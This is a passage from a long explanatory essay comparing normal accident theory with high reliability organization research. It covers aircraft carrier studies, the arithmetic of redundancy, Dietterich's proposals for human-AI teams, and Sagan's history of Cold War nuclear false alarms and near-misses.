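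Official investigations can also be biased. Perrow's student Leo Tasca took reports on four shipping collisions by the Coast Guard and the NTSB, which later investigated the Tempe crash, and compared them with the evidence in the resulting lawsuits. In determining the probable cause, the investigators had in all four cases neglected or ignored the facts that made the shipowners liable, and the courts ordered the owners to pay. Perrow had used one of those reports in his book. He suspected the bias arose because unions and other competing interests were weak in shipping, and he expected less of it in the NTSB's aviation work, where those interests were stronger.

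## High reliability organizations and the case for preventable accidents

Perrow's argument for inevitability depends partly on his claim that no organization can be centralized and decentralized at once. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that appeared to be both. These organizations ran technologies that could easily have killed many people, yet they had far fewer serious accidents than those hazards would suggest. The researchers called them high reliability organizations. According to *The beginnings of HRO research*, they used relative measures, such as collisions per aircraft movement or power cuts per hour of service, and did not require perfect safety.

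### The field studies

The group started with the federal air traffic control system, the grid operations of the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and peacetime flight operations on two US Navy aircraft carriers. It later added PG&E's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, explains that the researchers chose these cases deliberately and never meant to study a large sample. They mostly watched people at work. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that questionnaires were of little use because a researcher has to know the basics of an organization before writing one.

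On an aircraft carrier, a crew launches and lands jets on one short, moving runway and refuels them with their engines running. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson* under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. They concluded that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task that safe flying required. Much of the knowledge was unwritten, and almost the whole crew changed about every forty months.

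Rochlin and colleagues thought this turnover made the ship safer. Someone was always new, so nearly everyone was teaching or learning, and young officers kept questioning routines that longer-serving crew members defended. Crews usually adopted a new method only after a unit had shown in practice that it worked better. The Navy's flight manuals served as a record of past errors.

Their best example of redundancy (backup parts, people or checks) was the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Separate teams set four engines by hand for each aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can pull out the tailhook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. Crew members in two other places repeat the settings aloud, and up to a dozen people listen for anything unusual. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, requiring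 about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly praised one who was right. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), a critical review of both schools, cites a 1991 finding by La Porte and Paula Consolini that leaders in these organizations prioritized both safety and performance, and that everyone agreed on both goals.

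In 1999 the psychologist Karl Weick, with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, restated the findings as a set of habits. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, credits them with shifting the theory from an organization's structure to what its people do from moment to moment, which they called collective mindfulness. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, listed the habits for computer scientists, roughly as follows:

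1. Preoccupation with failure: people study every known mistake and near-miss, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
2. Reluctance to simplify: they bring in colleagues with different training so that an odd event gets more than one interpretation.
3. Sensitivity to operations: a small group always follows what the system is doing and asks whether the known inputs account for it.
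4. Commitment to resilience: teams practise handling surprises and improvising.
5. Under-specified structure, which later versions call deference to expertise: decisions go to whoever knows most, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt work.

These habits can disappear quickly. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for anaesthesia safety, cites the submarine *Greeneville*, whose sonar operator and flight control technician did not question their captain although their jobs required them to. According to the newsletter, the crew went from high to low reliability within hours.

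### Authority that changes with the tempo

Perrow's dilemma is that complexity calls for decentralized control and tight coupling for centralized control. It assumes that an organization has one way of making decisions, but the carriers changed how they made decisions with the pace of work. In quiet periods, orders came down the chain of command. In emergencies and busy flight operations, decisions moved to the people with the relevant expertise, whatever their rank, and managers stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. One senior officer compared these arrangements to overlays on the formal hierarchy. Constant training probably supplied much of the coordination that Perrow expected from central control, because people who had practised the same procedures could act separately without working against each other.

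Leveson and colleagues pointed out that a junior sailor on the deck crew could stop a landing but not order one. Because there is little other traffic near a carrier, stopping a landing is almost always safe, and the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

The operators at Three Mile Island had no such safe action, because the core still needed cooling after the reactor shut down. They were the people nearest the process, and they used their authority to cut back the pumps that were keeping the core covered. The carriers show that an organization can combine central and local control when people understand the danger in advance. Perrow's dilemma concerns interactions that nobody understands in advance, and the carrier studies provide little evidence about those.

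### Do good records prove good organization?

The Berkeley group looked for organizations with good records and described what those organizations had in common. This method cannot show that the shared practices caused the records, because organizations with poor records may also train constantly and check everything twice. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still selects its cases this way. Bourrier partly corrects for this by comparing four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon. She found that workers informally adjusted the rules often at some plants and rarely at others, and she traced the difference to how each plant was organized. But she compared how workers followed rules, and fewer adjustments do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

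The carrier study describes one ship whose training period the Navy shortened by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. Rochlin and colleagues reported visibly higher risks to people and equipment, but gave no figures. The case is still better evidence that training matters than any number of successful ships, because it shows what happened when training was cut.

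Another objection is that these organizations had unusually generous budgets and forgiving overseers. The shortened training counts against the claim about budgets, and Rochlin and colleagues wrote that the Navy worked under constant budgetary pressure. The claim about overseers has more support, since the referees of that exercise adjusted their evaluation procedures to allow for the cut. In peacetime the Navy could also delay or cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Leveson and colleagues argued that safety is easy to put first when it is nearly the organization's purpose. A company that sells products, or a space agency with a launch schedule, has to trade safety against other goals. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the International Space Station.

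Perrow also suspected the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. The 1987 article gives some grounds for this, since it appeared in the Naval War College's journal, thanked the Navy as a "gracious host" and warned against cutting time at sea. But the researchers would not have learned how the arresting gear worked if they had kept their distance.

Luck is a weaker explanation for the safety record of arresting gear than for that of nuclear power. Experienced deck officers estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, from which Rochlin and colleagues calculated a rate of about one in a million. At that rate, a ship would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million settings without an error, so the *Enterprise*'s clean record does not show that it was safer than the average carrier. At three errors per million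 the chance would fall to 5 per cent, so the true rate was probably very low, even allowing for luck. But the researchers could not tell how often crews had caught a wrong setting in time, because nobody recorded those errors.

A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety when the feared accident is rare. No regulator would accept a nuclear plant with a 1 in 100 chance of a major accident each year, but such a plant would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. A good record can also cover only one part of an organization. PG&E, whose grid and nuclear plant the Berkeley group admired, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010. Roberts lists that explosion among recent failures of reliability and accepts that the original research studied subunits that may not have represented their organizations as a whole.

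### What redundancy adds

The two theories differ most directly on redundancy. The Berkeley researchers considered it necessary, while Perrow thought that each added safeguard was another part that could interact with the rest of the system. The arithmetic of redundancy partly supports both views.

Suppose an alarm fails once in every 100 demands. If a second alarm fails equally often and independently, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each alarm's failures come from something that disables both, such as a power cut or a mistake by the technician who services them. This is a common-cause failure, and engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, in which β (beta) is the shared fraction of failures:

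P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081

Both alarms now fail together about 11 times in 10,000 demands, 11 times as often as the independent pair. The table shows how often all the alarms fail per million demands, assuming that a shared cause disables them all.

| Number of alarms | No shared failures | 5% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
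| 2 | 100 | 590 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 501 | 1,001 |

A second alarm is worth having in every column. Once some failures are shared, a third adds very little, because it can only help with the independent ones. If two alarms share 10 per cent of their failures, halving that fraction would help more than adding another alarm of the same kind.

Leveson and colleagues argued that redundancy protects against random breakdowns but not against mistakes in design. Their example was the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each joint in its booster rockets had a rubber seal, called an O-ring, and a second one as a backup, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. The backup also helped persuade managers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch. Uber's software is a clear case, because a second copy would have discarded Elaine Herzberg's recorded positions too. Uber's second operator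 would have been a much better backup, because the first operator's phone would not have distracted them.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, extended the argument from parts to people. He questioned the assumption, widespread after the attacks of September 2001, that more guards must make nuclear sites more secure. An extra guard could help a thief, causing the disaster the guard was supposed to prevent. Guards may also work less carefully when they expect others to notice what they miss, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

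If one inspector misses 10 per cent of defects, two equally careful inspectors working independently will together miss 1 per cent. But if each relaxes and misses more than about 32 per cent, the pair does worse than one careful inspector. *Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model based on Sagan's paper, reaches the same conclusion about a team whose members rely on one another's effort.

A backup can also hide a fault by working so smoothly that nobody repairs the part it replaced. If one alarm is broken a tenth of the time for this reason and the other fails in 1 of 100 demands, both fail together in about 10 of 10,000 demands, even if the failures are independent. Operators' greater confidence can cancel the remaining benefit. Two alarms that share a tenth of their failures are about nine times as reliable as one, so operators who respond by getting into dangerous situations nine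 times as often are no safer than before.

These examples show how redundancy could backfire but not how often it does. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as managers added guards. Common-cause failures could make the system less secure, and careless guards made that effect worse, but the tendency to take more risk did not make the system backfire. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied to Sagan that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not show that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit. The table above supports Bunn's view for the second alarm and Sagan's for the third.

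### Whether the theories conflict

Sagan did much to turn the two schools into rivals. His 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, a study of nuclear weapons accidents, called Perrow's theory pessimistic and the Berkeley group's optimistic. La Porte replied the following year that his group's research continued Perrow's and did not compete with it, but Perrow disagreed.

Perrow and La Porte can both be right about how often accidents happen. In the invented plant with 1,000 parts, much better parts raised the average time between dangerous coincidences from 4 years to 385. Perrow could still say that a coincidence would happen eventually, and La Porte could say that good organization had made one very unlikely in anyone's lifetime. They disagree about whether real organizations can improve that much in the most dangerous systems, and therefore about whether society should keep those systems, such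 as nuclear power, which Perrow wanted to give up.

*Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) defended an attempt to reconcile the theories by allowing a system's complexity and coupling to vary as it operates. Perrow rejected this, arguing that both properties are inherent in a system at all times, that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not people follow high reliability practices, and that high reliability theory could not explain such accidents. His reply fits badly with his earlier acceptance that most complex, tightly coupled systems had become more linear or gained slack over the years. The Snorre A blowout, in which a routine operation became complex once the crew lost control of the well, also supports the reconciliation. Neither point shows that high reliability practices would have prevented the blowout.

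Leveson and colleagues concluded that Perrow and the Berkeley group were describing different kinds of system. Perrow was concerned with design errors in complex, tightly coupled systems. Most of the Berkeley group's examples were loosely coupled by an engineer's definition, and redundancy worked in them because it guarded against random failures. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so they have time to correct a mistake. Rochlin and colleagues had noted that controllers deliberately stay far from their operating limits. They thought aircraft carriers worked much closer to theirs, but even a carrier crew could divert or delay aircraft in peacetime. If Leveson and colleagues are right, the field studies do not refute Perrow, because few of them dealt with the systems that worried him.

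The criticism applies to Perrow as well. Leveson and colleagues observed that nuclear weapons and airliners sit in the most dangerous part of his chart, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while mining, which he rated as loosely coupled, has killed many people. Perrow could answer that he was predicting only system accidents, not all accidents. But he conceded in a footnote that he may have inferred complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often accidents happened, which would weaken that answer.

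Accident records can't easily settle the dispute, because neither side stated in advance what accident rate would prove it wrong. A plane crash seems to favour Perrow, and a falling crash rate seems to favour his opponents. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, proposed a practical compromise in which an organization accepts that incidents will happen and becomes more reliable by learning from each one. This is hard to do. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear regulator was collecting more reports than it could analyse, and it missed the important one.

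### Human and machine teams

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, applied this research to AI in 2018. He argued that every AI system operates within some organization, and that in high-risk uses the people and the software together must function as a high reliability organization. He wanted AI systems to monitor themselves and the human team for anomalies and near-misses, to combine several different models so that one model's error would matter less, and to pass each problem to the person best able to handle it.

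Dietterich also argued against deploying AI where the surrounding organization could not achieve high reliability. His example was face recognition by the South Wales Police. In 15 deployments it correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. A police force can manage this if officers check every match before acting, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed has no time to check. Uber had a similar problem when concern about false alarms led it to delay emergency braking.

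Dietterich's most ambitious proposal was that AI should monitor the people for overconfidence, inattention and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. This would give software the authority that the Navy gave its most junior sailors, and here too halting would have to be safe. The monitor would also be one more safeguard that could fail or raise false alarms. He offered the proposal as a direction for research and reported no trial of it.

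Writers on AI safety have since applied the idea to the companies that develop the most advanced models and to the organizations that use them. Most of this writing starts from the older findings, and it has yet to produce field research comparable to the months the Berkeley group spent aboard ships. La Porte and Consolini wrote that high reliability organizations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and fairly stable processes. The idea's fit with AI developers is doubtful in this important respect, because they replace their models within months and cannot fully explain how any of them works. Dietterich concluded that society should deploy AI only in organizations that maintain high reliability, which would probably exclude most organizations now using it.

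## Nuclear weapons near-misses

Perrow and the Berkeley group disagreed about whether any organization could run the most dangerous systems safely for long, and most of the field studies had dealt with systems that had some slack. Scott Sagan looked for an answer in the American nuclear forces of the Cold War. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used near-misses documented in formerly classified archives to find out how close those forces had come to an accidental war or an accidental nuclear explosion.

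### Why nuclear weapons were a hard test

Perrow classed nuclear weapons as complex, tightly coupled systems, so his theory predicts that they will eventually have a serious accident. Yet the United States had gone more than 40 years without an accidental war or nuclear detonation. Lecture slides on the book's first chapter from UNESP, a Brazilian university, give this record as one of four reasons why Sagan thought the case should favour the high reliability school. The forces also had money for backups, strict discipline and constant drills, which the Berkeley group had linked to reliability. If Perrow's theory fit even these organizations, it would probably fit less careful ones too.

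Sagan could not compare accident rates because there had been no accidental wars. Instead, he worked out what each theory implied about behaviour inside the organizations, then checked the archives for that behaviour and for signs that it had affected safety. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society by a philosopher of social science, includes part of his comparison. In that passage, Sagan says the high reliability researchers thought a well-designed organization could make up for human weakness, and did not assume that people were perfectly rational.

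| Subject | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with other goals, including careers |
| Backups | They make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | They add interactions, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
| Decisions | People on the spot can respond well because they share training and values | Complexity calls for local control and tight coupling for central control |
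| Training | Constant drills keep people ready | Nobody can drill for events they have not imagined |
| Learning | Organizations learn from trial and error | People deny responsibility, report selectively and rewrite history |

The two columns are not exact opposites. An organization can learn from one accident and cover up the next, so the archives could show only which theory described the nuclear forces better overall.

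### The Cuban missile crisis

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, three days after President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the security fence for an intruder. He shot at it and sounded the sabotage alarm, which went to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the klaxon that signalled a Soviet attack. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* describes the pilots rushing to nuclear-armed aircraft and starting the engines, and quotes one of them. Sagan told Racket, a Minnesota news site, that a commander at Volk Field called Duluth for confirmation, learned that the alarm was false and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop the take-off.

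The aircraft were interceptors, meant to shoot down bombers over North America, so launching them by mistake would not have been an attack on the Soviet Union. But the pilots would have been carrying nuclear weapons and would have believed that war had begun, while many American bombers were also in the air.

Three days later, the warning system itself produced a false alarm. The Air Force had hurriedly turned three radars, built for other purposes, to watch for missiles from Cuba. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at the one in Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They mistook the satellite for a real missile and told NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, that it would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. That time passed without an explosion before anyone could act on the warning.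 The radars whose coverage overlapped with Moorestown's were not working. The operators had also received no notice of the satellite, because the unit that normally tracked satellites had been moved to other duties in response to the crisis.

At about the same hour Radio Moscow was broadcasting the Soviet decision to withdraw the missiles.

Sagan found other cases in which the crisis disrupted safe routines or people followed a routine that the crisis had made dangerous. On 26 October, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an Atlas missile in a test that the Air Force had scheduled before the crisis. No equipment failed and nobody broke a rule, but other missiles at the base now carried nuclear warheads. If Soviet intelligence knew that, it might have mistaken the test for an attack.

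### Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs

From the late 1950s the Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, kept some armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of these bombers, a B-52, leaked fuel from a wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs fell.

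As the aircraft broke up, it pulled the arming pins from one bomb much as a deliberate release would have. The bomb's parachute opened and most of the arming sequence ran, but a switch that the crew had left on "safe" prevented a detonation. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the weapons, wrote that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have closed it. The second bomb hit the ground without a parachute. Its switch had failed, and investigators found it in the "armed" position, but the bomb did not detonate because other steps in its arming sequence had not taken place.

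Sagan gave a whole chapter to the crash of a bomber that served as a backup to a warning radar. The United States had a large radar at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles. If commanders lost contact with it, they would need to know whether the cause was an attack or a broken line, so SAC kept an armed B-52 circling near the base to check. On 21 January 1968, seat cushions stowed near a heating vent caught fire in the cabin. The crew abandoned the aircraft, one of the seven men died, and the plane crashed onto the sea ice a few miles from the runway. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

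Sagan asked what would have happened if the bomber had crashed into the radar, or if one of the bombs had detonated. Commanders in the United States would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft meant to explain such a loss, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. The flight, which SAC had added to prevent a false alarm, therefore made a particularly convincing one possible. This outcome was still unlikely, since it required a crash in one particular place or a failure of the bombs' safety design.

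### False warnings in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack. A National Security Archive release of declassified documents puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Screens at SAC's headquarters and the Pentagon showed the same attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard.

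Software that NORAD used to test its computers by simulating an attack reached the live warning display by a route nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the failure. Pentagon briefers told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

Accounts differ on how much officers believed the screens. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes some scepticism from the start, because tension with Moscow was low, and says that radar sites reported no missiles. The headline on the National Security Archive's later release states that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an "attack was underway". That is hard to reconcile with the radar reports, and a headline is weak evidence. But the simulation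 was designed to look like an attack, so it was a much more convincing false alarm than those of the following year.

The 1980 alarms came from a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reported on them for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The test message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a faulty chip in a small communications computer began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

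The defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave President Carter a timeline in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) first showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes in, the Pentagon's screens also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220, all supposedly landed already. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to everyone else.

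Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. To end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, the Pentagon's duty officer called a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders. Under standing procedures, however, the conference also prompted Pacific Command to prepare its own airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. Perrow would have recognized this pattern, in which a step meant to end an alert set off another alert measure.

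For the next three days NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. When it reproduced the error on 6 June, SAC's screens again showed incoming missiles and the crews again started their engines. NORAD had installed a program change after the first alarm to catch a repeat, but the change did not work in time. An earlier alarm, on 28 May, had lasted six seconds, and the public did not know of it until the Archive published Brown's memos.

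### A Soviet alarm and a Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the system was newly in service and, unlike the American one, looked for missiles against the black of space beyond the edge of the Earth. That night, close to the autumn equinox, sunlight reflected from high clouds into the satellites' sensors at an angle that triggered the false alarm.

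Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that an American first strike would not consist of five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had never been certain. Relations between the two countries were very bad because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks before.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Some experts on Russian forces doubt that Yeltsin came close to deciding to launch.

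### Faults, organizations and superpower rivalry

In most of these cases the fault, the organizational failure and the structural pressure are fairly easy to tell apart.

| Case | Fault | Organizational failure | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Fuel leak | Routine flights with bombs that a break-up could partly arm | Fear of a surprise attack on bomber bases |
| Volk Field, 1962 | Miswired alarm | Nobody appears to have checked the alarm before armed interceptors depended on it | Rush to alert in a crisis |
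| Warning of 28 October 1962 | Satellite taken for a missile | Test run on live equipment; no notice of the satellite | Improvised radar watch with minutes of warning |
| Thule, 1968 | Cushions stowed by a heating vent | Armed backup stationed near the radar it was checking | Need to know at once whether an attack had begun |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data on live screens | Testing and warning not fully separated | Forces that react within minutes |
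| NORAD, 1980 | Failed chip | Test message in the format of a real warning; no view of outgoing messages | Crews had to start engines on any sign of attack |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Sunlight taken for missiles | New system in service before its weaknesses were known | Fear of an American first strike |
| Norway, 1995 | None | Notice did not reach the radar crew | Russian forces ready to launch at short notice |

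The faults were mostly ordinary, and the chip cost 46 cents. Hart and Goldwater, who were looking for organizational problems, found a serious one in how four Air Force commands shared management of the warning system, but saw no evidence that it had contributed to the June alarms. Other practices they described are closer to the cause. NORAD kept no record of incidents in which equipment sent out false data, though its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. Its computers went into service in 1979, based on a plan from 1968, and were bought under the same rules the government used for payroll machines.

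Short warning times explain why small faults had such large effects. According to the National Security Archive, satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the Soviet Union, but older systems gave only three to seven minutes for missiles from submarines off the coast. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, a military aide on the White House staff, to say that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

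That same autumn Odom argued against a plan to launch American missiles on an electronic warning alone, before any Soviet warhead had landed. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later a leading critic of such plans, thought the plan weakened older safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was real.

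Rivalry motivated such plans because each side feared losing its weapons before it could use them. It also affected how much each side relied on people. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could launch a retaliatory strike semi-automatically if nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership did not respond. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky forms of automation become. They add that automation can also give people more time to decide and reduce accidents if it is used well.

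Governments still had choices within this structure. After Thule, the United States stopped flying armed bombers on alert, without any agreement with Moscow, because it had long-range missiles that could survive an attack. It could have ended the flights after Goldsboro in 1961, or after a similar crash scattered plutonium in Spain in 1966. If a government counts as an agent, changing one agent's behaviour greatly reduced this risk. The short warning times were harder for either side to remove alone, because they depended on the other side's missiles at sea.

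### Learning and blame

Sagan's findings on learning are the best documented in the book, and the newer archives largely support them. He argued that defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or an individual with the wrong tape, which spared them from questioning the design of the command system. According to the Archive's summary of his view, they treated each false alarm as a separate defect and persuaded themselves that the system as a whole was foolproof.

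Brown was less complacent than Sagan's account of defence officials suggests. In a June 1980 memo he told Carter privately that he considered the situation "very serious" and that the alarms had weakened his confidence in the computers. He promised to be "brutally honest internally" and to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". In a later note he warned that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another alarm. The secrecy was as Sagan described, and nobody outside the government could check whether the repairs were adequate.

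Secrecy also caused trouble abroad. In November 1979 an official, apparently trying to make the warning sound less alarming, told the *New York Times* that it had not been urgent enough for anyone to notify senior leaders. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read in the press that the highest American officials had known nothing, and wrote to Carter that this worried him most. The Pentagon drafted a reply calling his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, thought the wording gratuitously insulting. He also wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

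The Soviets treated their own alarm in much the same way. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the crisis. He later said they could not reward him without blaming the influential people who had built the satellite system.

Other evidence shows that NORAD and SAC learned from the false alarms. Interceptors had taken off in November 1979, but none did in June 1980. On 6 June NORAD assessed the alarm as false almost at once, and SAC stood its crews down after 17 minutes, compared with 33 minutes three days earlier. Hart and Goldwater reported that NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack, added a display of what it was sending out, and built a separate site for testing. They also reported that SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with direct data from the sensors before alerting the crews. According to Blair, the warning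 system continued to fail after 1980, but the failures no longer triggered alert measures.

Officials did learn something, since some of these repairs addressed the design as well as the chip, but the repairs came late. A test tape helped to cause a false warning on a live system in October 1962, and test data did so again in November 1979. In June 1980 NORAD was still experimenting on the network that alerted the bombers. An organization that learned as the high reliability school described would probably have separated testing from operations long before then.

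### What near-misses prove

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" could anyone say that the country had been close to nuclear war during the June alarms, because trained people had recognized the errors and only people could order a response. They considered starting the bombers' engines a prudent precaution that did not send the aircraft towards a target. Supporters of land-based missiles still rely on this verdict. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, for example, uses it to answer critics who say that such missiles are on a hair trigger.

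In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, about one every four days. Four events in the same period led to a threat assessment conference, and three of those were false alarms. The fourth, in March 1980, concerned real Soviet missiles on a training exercise, one of which seemed for a time to be heading towards North America. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes the threatened area as including Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Nobody ever called a missile attack conference, the next step, which would have included the president.

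But June 1980 was an easy test of these safeguards because the numbers were plainly nonsense. Sagan argued that a false alarm could have had a worse outcome if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Hart and Goldwater worried about whether officers could have recognized a real attack that began amid false data. Guarding against one danger can increase the other, because each false alarm that officers correctly dismiss makes it easier to dismiss a real warning.

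In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), including the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, rejected the common view that deterrence explains why no one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. They described 13 cases of near use since 1962 and argued that the world had been lucky, because on several occasions one person's judgment, sometimes against protocol, averted a disaster. Petrov is the usual example. Another is Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on one of four Soviet submarines that the US Navy was hunting near Cuba in October 1962. He is said to have opposed his captain's wish to fire a nuclear torpedo. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) states that all four submarines had authority to launch without orders from Moscow, though historians dispute what their instructions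 were.

In his later work, Pelopidas uses luck to cover cases in which the procedures meant to control the weapons failed or played no part in averting disaster, so the term does not imply that chance alone decided the outcome. This definition makes the dispute partly testable. In June 1980 officers at several command posts independently reached the same conclusion, so who was on shift would have mattered little. In September 1983 a good deal may have depended on Petrov, who understood the system's weaknesses better than a typical duty officer. Yet if he had reported an attack, other people would have had to accept his report, and Soviet leaders might well have waited for radar confirmation. How close the world came to war that night depends on what they would have done, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

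The Chatham House cases range from technical false alarms to crises in which leaders may have considered using nuclear weapons deliberately. These crises show that deterrence can fail but have little bearing on theories of accidents.

Leveson and colleagues raised the more basic problem that the same near-miss can be evidence of luck or of robust defences. Survival alone does little to settle which, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each near-miss had the same chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The table gives the probability of avoiding disaster in all 13 cases, and in four times as many.

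| Chance that each ends in disaster | Survive 13 | Survive 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 59% |
| 5% | 51% | 7% |
| 10% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 5% | Under 0.01% |

If there were only 13 near-misses, the absence of a nuclear war is compatible with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each time or, with some luck, a 10 per cent chance. The record is therefore consistent with both excellent safeguards and good luck.

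Nobody knows how many nuclear near-misses there have been. In *Too Close for Comfort*, an article about the report, Aghlani argues that secrecy probably hides other cases, since governments want to avoid embarrassment. This is surely right, given that the alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed unknown for three decades and most Soviet records remain closed. If there were 52 near-misses rather than 13, each was probably less dangerous on average, because a 10 per cent chance of war each time would almost certainly have led to war over 52 near-misses. Survivors also cannot judge the record neutrally, since a full-scale war would have left few people to compile one.

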